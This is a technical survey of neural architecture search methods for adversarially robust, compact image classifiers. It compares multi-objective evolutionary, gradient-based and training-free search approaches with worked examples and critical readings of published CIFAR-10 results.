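Here f_previous and f_next are the values of the candidate's two neighbours when the front is sorted by that objective. The best and worst candidates on any objective get an infinite distance. A, B and C all do, so a larger front shows the calculation better. Suppose four networks have clean and robust errors of (18, 72), (20, 66), (21, 65) and (26, 58). The distance is 3/8 + 7/14 = 0.88 for (20, 66) and 6/8 + 8/14 = 1.32 for (21, 65). If only three networks can be kept, (20, 66) is dropped because it has the smallest distance.

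Each generation of a population of N networks then works as follows:

1. Select parents, preferring a better front and, within a front, a larger crowding distance.
2. Create N children by crossover, which combines two parents, and mutation, which makes small random changes.
3. Train and score each child.
4. Merge parents and children, rank all 2N, and fill the next population front by front. If the last front doesn't fit, keep its members with the largest crowding distance.

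If there were room for three networks, A, B and C would survive. Parents compete with their children in the last step, so one bad generation cannot eliminate a good network.

Crossover requires describing each network as a list. Suppose the list gives the operation in each of four layers, and the parents are (3×3 convolution, pooling, 5×5 convolution, skip) and (5×5 convolution, skip, 3×3 convolution, 3×3 convolution). Joining the first half of the first parent to the second half of the second gives (3×3 convolution, pooling, 3×3 convolution, 3×3 convolution). A mutation might then replace the pooling with a skip. Liu and Jin's lists also record which earlier outputs each operation uses, so evolution can change the connections.

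### Measuring a whole front

A multi-objective search returns a front, so comparing two searches requires a way to score fronts. The usual score is hypervolume, the size of the region that the front dominates, bounded by a reference point worse than all the candidates. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

Suppose three networks have clean and robust errors P (20, 70), Q (26, 62) and R (30, 50). Liu and Jin set the reference point at 1.1 times the worst value of each objective, which here gives (33, 77). The area between P and the reference point is 13 × 7 = 91. Q adds 7 × 8 = 56 and R adds 3 × 12 = 36, for a total of 183. Without Q, the total would be 151.

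The score depends on the reference point. With (33, 77), removing P would lower the hypervolume by 42 and removing R would lower it by only 36. With (40, 80), removing P would lower it by 60 and removing R by 120. Hypervolumes from papers that use different reference points are therefore not comparable. A search also computes hypervolume from its own quick estimates of accuracy, so a rising value doesn't show that the finished networks are more robust.

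### What a weighted sum misses

A simpler approach is to add the errors with fixed weights and look for the lowest total:

w · clean error + (1 − w) · robust error

The totals for P, Q and R are:

| w | P (20, 70) | Q (26, 62) | R (30, 50) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | R |
| 0.6 | 40.0 | 40.4 | 38.0 | R |
| 0.7 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 36.0 | P |
| 0.8 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 34.0 | P |

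Q scores better than P only when w is below 0.57, and better than R only when w is above 0.75, so no weighted sum selects it. This is because Q lies above the straight line from P to R, on which a network with 26% clean error would have 58% robust error. Yet no network dominates Q, so NSGA-II would keep it along with P and R. A designer who can accept at most 27% clean error might well want Q, since its robust error is eight points lower than P's.

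The weighted sum's choice also switches from R to P as w passes two thirds, so a small change in w around that value changes clean error by ten points. In *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, Ou, Feng and Sun (2024) object that most earlier robust searches add a robustness term with a fixed coefficient, and that the results depend heavily on its value.

### Following a common descent direction

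NSGA-II has to score every child. Differentiable search instead trains one supernet and adjusts the architecture by gradient descent. The best-known version is DARTS, which Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published in 2019. Each connection in a DARTS cell computes a mixture of all the candidate operations. The share of operation o is

p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α), summed over the operations

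If three operations have α values of 1, 0 and −1, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Training alternates between adjusting the ordinary weights θ on half of the training pictures and adjusting the architecture values α on the other half. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share on each connection, and the designer trains the resulting network from scratch.

With two objectives there are two gradients with respect to α, u₁ and u₂, and they may point in conflicting directions. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri described in 2012, finds the shortest vector that mixes them:

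d = γu₁ + (1 − γ)u₂, with γ between 0 and 1 chosen to minimize ‖d‖²

For two objectives the solution is

γ = (u₂ − u₁)·u₂ / ‖u₁ − u₂‖²

cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose u₁ = (6, 0) and u₂ = (−1, 1). Equal weights would give the direction (2.5, 0.5). A small step of size s against it lowers the first objective by 15s but raises the second by 2s. MGDA gives γ = 8/50 = 0.16 and d = (0.12, 0.84), and a step against this direction lowers both objectives by 0.72s. If d is zero, no small step improves both, and the algorithm stops.

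This avoids a fixed weight but still depends on the scale of the objectives. Whenever MGDA uses both gradients, it lowers both objectives at the same rate in whatever units they have. Ou and colleagues multiply the adversarial loss by 0.1 before computing d. With plain gradient steps, the original adversarial loss would then fall ten times as fast as the clean loss. Each run also produces only one network, so tracing a front requires many runs, and MGDA doesn't spread the resulting networks along the front as crowding distance would.

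### What the gradient searches found

*Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents E2RNAS, one of the few searches to treat size as an objective. A parameter count jumps when one operation replaces another, so E2RNAS uses the expected count under the shares p_o. If an operation with 10,080 weights has a share of 67% and the alternatives have no weights, the expected count is about 6,700. The expected count changes smoothly with α, although the final network will have either all 10,080 weights or none.

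In its architecture search, E2RNAS uses MGDA to minimize both the loss on clean validation images and the expected parameter count. Robustness affects the search only through the supernet's weights, which E2RNAS trains on images from a one-step attack. An architecture can therefore score well in the search without being tested under attack.

For the final test, Yue and colleagues varied each architecture's width to produce several sizes. They label the sizes in "MB", but the numbers match parameter counts given elsewhere in millions.

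| Network | Million parameters | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD at ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.3 | 97.4% | 6.6% |
| E2RNAS | 3.4 | 96.4% | 10.2% |
| DARTS | 1.1 | 96.9% | 3.9% |
| E2RNAS | 1.0 | 95.1% | 7.8% |
| DARTS | 0.4 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| E2RNAS | 0.4 | 94.0% | 6.8% |

E2RNAS improved on DARTS at every size, but none of these networks is robust. They misclassify more than 89% of the attacked images, even though the attack's perturbation budget is a quarter of the usual one. PC-DARTS, a search with no robustness goal, reached 9.5% accuracy under attack with 3.6 million parameters. The final networks apparently had ordinary training, so the results don't show which architecture would do better after adversarial training.

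Replacing MGDA with equal weights lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and PGD accuracy by 1.5 points at the same size, which is fair evidence that MGDA's common descent direction helps. Adversarial training during the search helped less, raising PGD accuracy from 8.9% to 9.6% at about 2.1 million parameters but lowering clean accuracy by 1.35 points. The search took 0.84 days on one GPU, compared with 0.60 for DARTS.

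ARNAS, the method of Ou and colleagues, measures robustness while choosing the architecture. It applies MGDA to the loss on clean validation images and the loss on images attacked with 7-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Its search space allows the cells near the input to differ from those near the output, while DARTS repeats the same two kinds of cell throughout the network. Ou and colleagues compared the resulting network with networks from other searches after PGD training. All of the other searches in the table except P-DARTS aimed at robustness.

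| Network | Million parameters | Million FLOPs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRNA | 2.0 | 336 | 80.9% | 44.9% |
| P-DARTS | 3.4 | 551 | 85.4% | 48.5% |
| RACL | 3.6 | 569 | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| AdvRush | 4.2 | 669 | 85.6% | 49.3% |
| NADAR | 4.4 | 700 | 86.2% | 50.4% |
| ARNAS | 4.5 | 1,270 | 85.9% | 52.7% |
| ABanditNAS-10 | 5.2 | 794 | 90.6% | 16.0% |

ABanditNAS-10 resisted only weak attacks. It kept 81.3% accuracy under FGSM, far more than any other network here, but 16.0% under AutoAttack.

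P-DARTS, which optimized clean accuracy alone, did about as well as RACL and better than DSRNA. So a good search for clean accuracy gives much of the benefit, as long as the final network is trained adversarially. DSRNA is the only network in the table close to MobileNetV2 in size, and it scores almost the same as a PGD-trained MobileNetV2 in Li and colleagues' comparison (80.0% clean, 45.1% under AutoAttack). The training settings differ, but these results give no sign that robust search improved on the hand-designed network at two million parameters.

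ARNAS has a clear lead under AutoAttack, but most of it seems to come from the widths, which Ou and colleagues set by hand. Using separate cells near the output while keeping the usual widths raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.8% to 52.4%. Changing the widths as well raised it to 55.9% and increased clean accuracy by almost three points. The new widths put more channels in the early layers, which work on the largest grids. This adds a lot of arithmetic but few parameters, so the network is compact by parameter count but slow for its size. MGDA contributed less. Compared with a fixed coefficient, it raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 85.9% and improved robustness somewhat.

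### Robustness scores in evolutionary search

To save computation, MORAS, the method of Liu and Jin, tests each candidate against just one attack, chosen at random from five: FGSM, PGD, two variants of these, and FGSM pictures made to fool a separate VGG network. Some attacks are stronger than others, so the raw errors are not comparable. Liu and Jin therefore first measured 18 hand-designed networks and score each candidate as

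(error under the attack − mean error of the 18) / standard deviation of the 18

Suppose the 18 networks have a mean error of 60% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A candidate with 58% error then scores −0.5. A candidate whose error is 1 point below the mean under an attack with a standard deviation of 2 points gets the same score.

NSGA-II minimizes this score and the clean error. With a population of 30 and 50 generations, MORAS examined 1,500 architectures, training each for 15 epochs on 10,000 images with a one-step attack. The total training equals 4,500 passes through the full CIFAR-10 training set, or about 22 ordinary runs of 200 epochs. Each candidate was then scored on only 2,000 images, so the scores have a standard error of about one percentage point. A mediocre network that happens to draw an easy attack can also stay in the population for many generations.

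The search scores were unreliable. The final front on CIFAR-10 had four networks. After Liu and Jin retrained them on all the images for 30 epochs, one network was more accurate than two of the others, both on clean images and under all five attacks. Those two therefore did not belong on the front, although one of them had the best robustness score of all during the search.

The best of the four reached 84.1% clean accuracy and 39.7% under 7-step PGD. A search for clean accuracy alone, followed by the same training, gave 83.6% and 37.0%. The gain is modest, and each search was run only once. After longer training with a better one-step method, the most robust MORAS network reached 82.8% clean accuracy and 58.4% under 50-step PGD, compared with 46.9% under the same attack for a wide ResNet. A gap this large needs confirmation under AutoAttack.

 

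Two results raise doubts about whether the attacks worked properly. PGD lowered this network's accuracy by only one point more than FGSM did, compared with about ten points more for the network of Mądry and colleagues, so PGD may have been failing. In the shorter training runs, accuracy was 74% under PGD without its random start and 40% with it, which is hard to explain if both attacks worked properly. MORAS does not take size into account, and Liu and Jin give no parameter counts.

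Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, took a different approach and left adversarial training out of the search, in order to find architectures that resist attacks by design. NERO-Net can vary the number of layers, their widths, their connections and the training settings. It combines clean accuracy C and adversarial accuracy A into one score:

F = 17CA / (C + 16A)

This score is a weighted harmonic mean that gives clean accuracy 16 times the weight of adversarial accuracy. The best candidate had C = 87.5% and A = 33.3%, for a score of 0.798. For that candidate, one more percentage point of clean accuracy raises the score as much as about 2.3 more points of adversarial accuracy.

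The quantity A is the accuracy under FGSM among pictures that the network classifies correctly without an attack. A network that gives every picture the same answer could score 100%, so the program penalizes candidates that choose one class more than 90% of the time. Valentim and colleagues used FGSM because a stronger attack would have reduced the accuracy of nearly every undefended candidate to zero, so the search could not have ranked them.

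Each of the five runs started from NSGA-Net, a published network with 3.37 million parameters, and evaluated 400 candidates, each trained for at most 30 minutes, or up to 200 hours of training per run. The winning network had 26.72 million parameters, eight times the starting number, because the score did not penalize size.

| Network | Million parameters | Clean accuracy after PGD training | AutoAttack, all test pictures |
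|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net | 3.37 | 84.9% | about 40% |
| NERO-Net | 26.72 | 84.1% | 34.0% |

The search therefore made the network larger and less robust under the attack it was meant to resist. (The 40% that Valentim and colleagues report for NERO-Net in their abstract excludes images the network misclassified before the attack.) With ordinary training, NERO-Net beat NSGA-Net under FGSM, by 44.8% to 38.0%, but PGD reduced both to almost zero.

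Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needs different training settings, which is possible. After PGD training, it was also about eight points more accurate than NSGA-Net against attacks that limit the total squared change.

### Fitting a network into a size limit

Another group of methods starts from a limit on size or computation. *ProARD* (2025) runs NSGA-II on predicted clean and robust accuracy and accepts only student networks within a chosen number of FLOPs. *LRNAS* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is a differentiable search designed specifically for lightweight networks. It estimates how much each component in the search space contributes, then greedily selects beneficial components while keeping the model small.

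Greedy selection is fast but can miss good combinations. Suppose the size limit is 10. One component has a benefit of 6 and a size of 6, and two others each have a benefit of 4 and a size of 5. Taking the most beneficial component first leaves no room for either of the others, so the total benefit is 6 instead of 8. Feng and colleagues report that LRNAS finds better lightweight networks than competing methods.

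RC-NAS, from Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, uses reinforcement learning to shrink a large teacher network. A program called the agent decides how much width and depth to keep in each stage of the teacher. The smaller network then has adversarial training, and the agent receives a reward:

C(2 − C) · (robust accuracy of the small network / robust accuracy of the teacher)

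where C is the share of the teacher that the agent has removed. Removing half of the teacher without losing robustness earns 0.75. Removing 80% and keeping nine tenths of the robustness earns 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.86, so the agent learns to prefer the smaller network. Exceeding the computation limit carries a penalty that grows during training, until the reward is −1 whatever the accuracy.

The smallest network Wang and colleagues report has 18.8 million parameters, well above the compact range. It reached 86.3% clean accuracy and 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.5% and 54.4% for a hand-designed network of about the same size. General training of the agent took about 45 hours, and adapting it to a particular teacher and dataset took another 3 to 9.5 hours.

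These robust accuracies are doubtful, however. When Wang and colleagues raised the PGD budget from 4/255 to 16/255, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 60.2%, though a budget four times as large should do far more damage. The hand-designed network showed the same pattern, so the problem is probably the test, not the architecture. Their description suggests they generated the adversarial images using the teacher and reused them on the smaller networks, which would be a much weaker test than attacking each network directly.

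*RNAS-CL* (2023) reports that a search guided by a robust teacher found a network ten times smaller than a MobileNetV2 distilled with ARD. The smaller network's clean accuracy was 14.5 points higher, and its PGD accuracy was only about one point lower. If these results held under AutoAttack, a network of roughly 0.2 million parameters would avoid most of the usual trade-off. That would contradict most of the evidence on small networks, so the result needs independent confirmation.

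### Size as an objective or a constraint

| Method | What it optimizes | Role of size |
|---|---|---|
| E2RNAS | Clean loss and parameter count | Objective, with a lower limit |
| RC-NAS | Robust accuracy and compression | Part of the reward, plus a limit on computation |
| LRNAS | Accuracy and robustness | Constraint when selecting components |
| ProARD | Predicted clean and robust accuracy | Constraint on FLOPs |
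| ARNAS | Clean and adversarial loss | Ignored in the search |
| MORAS | Clean error and error under a random attack | Ignored |
| NERO-Net | Combined accuracy score | Ignored |

Size works well as a constraint when the designer knows the limit. If a device can hold 2.1 million parameters, networks A and E from the first example are too large, and the choice is between B and C. Treating size as an objective is more useful when the limit is undecided, because the front shows how much accuracy the designer can gain by allowing more parameters.

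A third objective makes the search harder because it tends to put more networks in the first front, which makes the ranking less helpful for choosing between them. If the measures were unrelated, a merged population of 60 random candidates would have about 5 networks in its first front with two objectives and about 12 with three.

Size is also the easiest objective to improve. The smallest network in a population is always on the first front and has an infinite crowding distance, so NSGA-II keeps it even if its predictions are useless. E2RNAS had a similar problem because it set no lower limit on size. It chose a network with 1.37 million parameters, 91.7% clean accuracy and 4.4% PGD accuracy, while a DARTS network with 1.1 million parameters reached 96.9% clean accuracy and nearly the same PGD accuracy. A designer can avoid both extremes of size by limiting the search space to compact networks,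 as in TAM-NAS, whose candidates have about two million parameters.

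## Estimating a candidate's robustness without training it fully

Adversarially training every candidate in full takes too long for most architecture searches. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, did so to build a benchmark called NAS-RobBench-201. It covers 6,466 small networks on three image datasets, and the training took about 107,000 GPU hours, or 5.5 hours per network on each dataset. At that rate, a search that trains 1,000 candidates on one dataset would take seven and a half months on one GPU.

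Searches therefore rely on estimates that take less computation. Some give each candidate weights from a supernet and then attack it, some predict its robustness from other candidates' results, and some compute a score from its untrained weights. These estimates can reject poor architectures fairly well but are less reliable at ranking the best ones, which often differ by a point or less.

### Getting the order right

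An estimate can be wrong about every candidate's robust accuracy and still guide a search perfectly, as long as it puts the candidates in the right order. Researchers usually measure this with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of candidates, and dᵢ is the difference between candidate i's rank by the estimate and its rank by true robust accuracy. A value of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

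A high correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice. If an estimate ranks ten networks correctly except that it reverses the top three, the rank differences for those three are 2, 0 and −2, so ρ = 1 − 48/990 = 0.95, yet the search picks the third-best network. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that rankings by clean and robust accuracy agreed well among the poor networks but differed among the best, so a search for clean accuracy will find a fairly robust network but probably not the most robust one.

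### Shared weights and RobNet

RobNet, which Minghao Guo and colleagues published in 2020, brought supernets to the search for robust architectures. The supernet contains every candidate as a subnet. For each batch, a typical training program picks one subnet, runs PGD against it and updates only that subnet's weights. After training, the search scores a candidate by copying its weights from the supernet and attacking it.

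Training one network for 110 epochs on 50,000 pictures with 7-step PGD takes about 44 million gradient computations. Attacking a finished subnet on 10,000 pictures takes 70,000, about 600 times fewer.

The borrowed weights are a compromise between many subnets, though, and suit some better than others. Suppose subnets A and B share a single weight w, and their robust errors are 20 + 4(w − 1)² percent and 19 + (w − 3)² percent. B is better when they are trained separately, with 19% error against A's 20%. Training them together minimizes the sum of the two errors, which gives w = 1.4. A then has 20.6% error and B has 21.6%, so the search picks A. The order of subnets in TAM-NAS did change after retraining.

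Some searches fine-tune each subnet's inherited weights for a few steps before attacking it, as Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022) note in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*. This brings the weights closer to those the subnet would have if trained alone, but it adds training for every candidate.

RobNet's gain was small in later measurements. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) lists a RobNet with 5.6 million parameters at 85.0% clean accuracy and 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. P-DARTS, whose search did not aim for robustness, did just as well with 3.4 million parameters. Guo and colleagues did not report how much compute the RobNet search took, but Feng, Ou and colleagues put it at more than 3.3 GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day).

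### ProARD: one network for many devices

If the finished network keeps the weights it had when the search scored it, retraining cannot change the ranking of the candidates. *ProARD*, by Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, takes this approach. It trains one supernet, which they call a dynamic network, and a designer can then extract a student for each device and use it without retraining.

Students from the Dynamic ResNet differ in three ways: the width of each block's output, the depth (the number of blocks in each stage) and the expansion, which sets the number of channels inside a block. In the Dynamic MobileNet, filter sizes of 3, 5 or 7 take the place of width. With five stages of two to four blocks, and three widths and three expansions per block, the number of students is

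(9² + 9³ + 9⁴)⁵ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹

The largest network acts as the teacher, and training gradually adds smaller students:

1. Train the largest network with TRADES for 300 epochs.
2. For 120 epochs, sample students that differ only in width, or in filter size for MobileNet.
3. For another 120 epochs, vary depth as well.
4. For the last 120 epochs, vary expansion as well.

The RSLAD loss trains the students by comparing their outputs with the teacher's outputs on clean images. Because the students are parts of the teacher, training them also changes the teacher.

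Mousavi and colleagues also trained dynamic networks by sampling students of every size from the start. Compared with that version, gradual training raised the clean accuracy of the most accurate ResNet student by 13 points and the robust accuracy of the most robust one by 14. For MobileNet, the gains were 10 and 5 points. A likely reason is that small students disturb the shared weights less when slightly larger ones have already been trained with them.

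Attacking 10¹⁹ students is impossible, so ProARD predicts their accuracies. Mousavi and colleagues measured the clean accuracy and the 20-step PGD accuracy of 2,000 students, then trained a small fully connected network to predict both from a student's widths, depths and expansions. On 300 other students, the typical error was about 0.7 percentage points for each accuracy. NSGA-II then searched for 100 generations using the predicted accuracies, within the FLOPs limit.

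The search looks for the highest predictions, and these tend to be too high, so even an error of 0.7 points matters. If 100 students were equally robust and their prediction errors were independent, the one with the highest prediction would appear about 1.8 points more robust than it was. Similar students probably have similar errors, which makes the effect smaller. A designer can correct for it by attacking the few finalists directly.

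The CIFAR-10 results are:

| Network | Training | Million parameters | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | TRADES | 4.21 | 80.0% | 52.2% | 48.6% |
| MobileNetV3 | RSLAD | 4.21 | 81.2% | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| Dynamic MobileNet student | ProARD | 5.28 | 80.6% | 55.0% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-50 | TRADES | 23.52 | 84.7% | 59.7% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-50 | RSLAD | 23.52 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
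| Dynamic ResNet student | ProARD | 24.94 | 87.0% | 62.8% | 54.2% |

The searched MobileNet performs about as well as a separately distilled MobileNetV3. It is 0.4 points more accurate under PGD and 0.6 points less accurate on clean images, with a quarter more parameters and the same FLOPs. The ResNet student improves on both measures but is far too large for the compact range. On CIFAR-100, both ProARD students are slightly less robust under PGD than their RSLAD counterparts (27.8% against 28.7% for MobileNet), though more accurate on clean images. None of these figures comes from AutoAttack.

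For compact networks, then, ProARD mainly saves computation when a designer needs many of them. Mousavi and colleagues report that it uses 60 times fewer GPU hours than separate RSLAD training for 50 devices. That is hard to reconcile with their training schedule, because all of ProARD would have to take less computation than one separate distillation. If each distillation took 300 epochs, 50 of them would take 15,000. ProARD's 660 epochs would be about 23 times fewer, and the saving would be smaller after counting the attacks on 2,000 students. The 60-fold figure might be right if every separate run includes training its own large teacher. Even a 20-fold saving would matter to a company with 50 kinds of device, but for a single device ProARD probably takes longer than separate training.

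### Combining cheap and costly evaluations

A search can also score every candidate roughly and a few of them more carefully. Liu, Cheng and Jin call this bi-fidelity search and use it in MORAS-SH, a successor to MORAS. MORAS-SH adversarially trains a supernet on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and keeps 10,000 for validation. The rough evaluation measures a subnet's clean error and its error under attack on a fifth of the validation pictures, and the careful one uses all 10,000. Both use weights taken from the supernet and attack with FGSM instead of 7-step PGD, which makes the attack about eight times faster.

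Liu, Cheng and Jin use the results that take the most computation to train a surrogate, a model that predicts the average of a subnet's clean and adversarial errors from its architecture. A plain list of operations is a poor input because a small change in the list can change the network's computation a lot. They therefore use the GATES encoder, which imitates the flow of data through the network. It sends a vector along each connection, multiplies it by a learned mask for the operation there, and adds the vectors where connections meet. The surrogate takes the resulting 128 numbers as input.

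The search then works as follows:

1. Evaluate 200 architectures on all the validation pictures and fit the surrogate to the results.
2. Run NSGA-II with a population of 100 and three objectives: the two cheap errors and the surrogate's prediction.
3. Every 20 generations, give 10 promising or uncertain candidates the costly evaluation and refit the surrogate.
4. After three days, evaluate the whole front on all the validation pictures, and adversarially train the survivors from scratch.

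The third objective keeps a candidate in the search if it scores well on either the quick evaluation or the surrogate. In three days, the search produced a front of 91 networks with one kind of surrogate and 43 with another. Quick evaluation alone gave 13 networks, and slow evaluation alone gave 5 because it completed only a few generations. The networks from quick evaluation looked competitive before retraining, but afterward most of the MORAS-SH networks beat them. Liu, Cheng and Jin do not report repeated searches, so chance may explain part of the difference.

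Using more images only reduces sampling error, here from about one percentage point to half a point. The larger evaluation still uses weights that favour some subnets over others and an attack weaker than PGD, so the surrogate also learns the resulting errors.

After PGD training, the networks compared as follows on CIFAR-10. Liu, Cheng and Jin took the figures for RobNet and MSRobNet from earlier papers.

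| Network | Million parameters | Million FLOPs | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.30 | 182 | 77.0% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.17 | 1,110 | 83.9% | 51.9% |
| RobNet | 5.49 | 1,560 | 82.8% | 52.7% |
| MSRobNet | 5.30 | 1,588 | 84.8% | 53.4% |
| MORAS-SH, most robust | 5.42 | 1,471 | 85.6% | 53.1% |

MORAS-SH improved on RobNet mainly in clean accuracy. The search that produced MSRobNet trains eight supernets of different widths, so that its estimates suit a particular network size. Each supernet takes about two days and the search takes one more, for a total of roughly 17 days, compared with five for MORAS-SH. The two methods' results are nearly the same, though MSRobNet was slightly more robust on CIFAR-100 than any of the MORAS-SH networks.

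The MORAS-SH row may be a little optimistic. Liu, Cheng and Jin fully trained 16 networks and reported six chosen for their trade-offs, which favours networks that did well by luck. The network in the table gains five points under PGD but needs eight times as much arithmetic as MobileNetV2, which would be a lot of computation for a phone.

### Scores from untrained networks

The cheapest estimates use a network's random starting weights and need no training at all. Researchers call them zero-cost proxies. Many were designed to predict clean accuracy, and Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, found that some of these also help to predict robustness. Feng, Ou and colleagues designed one for robustness, here called ZCPRob:

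R = −exp(k · t) · c

where a higher R should mean a more robust network and t stands for training time. The factor c measures how sharply the loss curves around a picture:

c = ‖l(x + hz) − l(x)‖ / h

Here l(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, z is the direction of an FGSM step scaled to length 1, and h is a small distance. If the gradient changes quickly along z, an attacker may be able to raise the loss much more than the initial slope suggests.

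Suppose a picture has two pixel values, h = 0.1, and two networks both have a gradient of (0.3, −0.4) at that picture. In the first network, the gradient at the shifted picture is (0.5, −0.5), a change of (0.2, −0.1), so c = 2.24. In the second, the gradient at the shifted picture is (0.32, −0.42), so c = 0.28. With k·t = 0.5 for both, the first network scores −3.7 and the second −0.5, so the search ranks the second higher.

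The other factor uses k, which compares how the weights affect the network's output on different pictures. For each pair of pictures, the program multiplies the two gradients of the output with respect to 50 sampled weights in each layer and sums the products. The average of these sums over all pairs and layers is k. A high k suggests that the network would fit clean pictures quickly, and it lowers the score because of the minus sign in the formula.

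The theory behind that sign is weaker than it looks. The derivation starts from an upper bound on the adversarial loss after training, in which a higher k makes the loss smaller. Computing that k requires adversarial images, so Feng, Ou and colleagues replaced it with a k computed from clean images. They also reversed the sign, because they had found that a higher clean-image k goes with lower adversarial accuracy. The sign therefore depends largely on an observed correlation, which may not hold in every search space.

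The factor c has a similar problem. Curvature is a good guide to adversarial loss if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Feng, Ou and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which this alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. The score, however, uses untrained networks. It also has no obvious way to detect a narrow network whose layers will die during PGD training.

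Feng, Ou and colleagues used the score to find a reasonable network with very little compute. They scored 1,000 random architectures from the DARTS search space in 0.017 GPU days, about 25 minutes, and adversarially trained the highest-scoring one. It has 3.4 million parameters and reached 85.6% clean accuracy and 50.0% under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack accuracy is about 1.5 points higher than that of P-DARTS, which is the same size. ARNAS is still 2.7 points more robust than the ZCPRob network, but it uses more than twice as much arithmetic.

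### The R-Score of TRNAS

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRNAS*, combine two other measurements of an untrained network into an R-Score. Linear activation capability is meant to capture how sensitive the network is to small local changes, and feature consistency, which draws on the Lipschitz constant, is meant to capture how stable it is under larger ones. An evolutionary search maximizes the score, and a selection step keeps candidates that are both robust and compact.

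Scoring one network takes 2.42 seconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 4.66 seconds for ZCPRob, according to the TRNAS supplement. The search scores about 1,000 networks and takes 0.02 GPU days, or roughly half an hour. It scores networks with 8 cells, but the finished network has 20, so it also assumes that the candidates' ranking stays the same at greater depth.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, which few other groups have done:

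| Method | Million parameters | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRoZe | 5.5 | 83.3% | 52.6% |
| ZCPRob | 3.4 | 85.6% | 52.8% |
| TRNAS, average of 20 searches | 3.4 ± 0.3 | 85.9% ± 0.5 | 53.0% ± 0.4 |

CRoZe is an earlier training-free score that compares a network's behaviour on clean and perturbed images. The average TRNAS network is 0.2 points more robust than the ZCPRob network, a smaller difference than the variation between TRNAS searches. The comparison is slightly unfair to TRNAS because the other two rows show the best published results for their methods. Even so, the evidence that TRNAS is fast and repeatable is stronger than the evidence that it finds more robust networks.

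R-Score may tell candidates apart better than CRoZe or ZCPRob. The supplement shows groups of networks that received the same CRoZe or ZCPRob score although their true robust accuracies differed by several points. The tied ZCPRob scores are all around 10¹⁰⁰ in size, which suggests that the exponential in the formula had reached a numerical limit.

Activation-based scores can also systematically mislead a search. *Beyond the Limits* (2025) describes cases in which they correlate negatively with a network's performance, and attributes this to ignoring the effect of non-linearity. These cases do not involve adversarial attacks, but they are a good reason to test any such score in the search space where it will be used.

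### Checking the estimates on NAS-RobBench-201

NAS-RobBench-201 makes such a test possible. Each network in it repeats a cell with six connections, and each connection has one of five operations. That allows 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but many of them compute the same thing, leaving 6,466 distinct networks. For each one, the benchmark lists clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and PGD after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. A researcher can run a search and look up the measured accuracies of the network it picks. Wu and colleagues found that the networks ranked similarly on all three datasets, so a ranking from CIFAR-10 is useful on the others.

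An earlier table by Jung and colleagues (2023) covers the same architectures after ordinary training. Feng, Ou and colleagues point out that strong attacks reduce those networks' accuracy to nearly zero, so the table can only test how well a score predicts robustness to weak attacks. A score that does well on this test may be a poor guide to which network will benefit most from adversarial training.

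Yang, Zhu and colleagues ran several searches on NAS-RobBench-201 with up to 1,000 evaluations each, and took the DARTS and AdvRush results from the benchmark. The PGD attack uses ε = 8/255.

| Search | How it estimates quality | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network in the benchmark | – | 79.6% | 48.1% |
| TRNAS | Training-free score for robustness | 79.6% | 48.1% |
| SWAP | Training-free score for clean accuracy | 78.2% | 47.2% |
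| ZCPRob | Training-free score for robustness | 77.9% | 47.0% |
| PA&DA | Supernet, clean accuracy | 76.0% | 46.7% |
| LRNAS | Gradient search, robustness | 72.9% | 44.3% |
| AdvRush | Gradient search, robustness | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | Gradient search, clean accuracy | 33.2% | 21.3% |

TRNAS found the best network, but the 130 evaluations it needed were the best case according to the supplement, so a typical run may do worse. SWAP does not measure robustness, yet it did as well as ZCPRob. The networks from the next four searches were within 1.5 points of the best one under PGD, and differences that small are hard to tell from chance.

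All the large failures came from gradient searches. Shared weights alone do not explain these failures, because PA&DA also shares weights through a supernet and came close to the best result. The network DARTS keeps at the end can be very different from the mixture of operations it tested. DARTS also tends to fill cells with skip connections, which pass data through unchanged, and a network made mostly of these has very little capacity.

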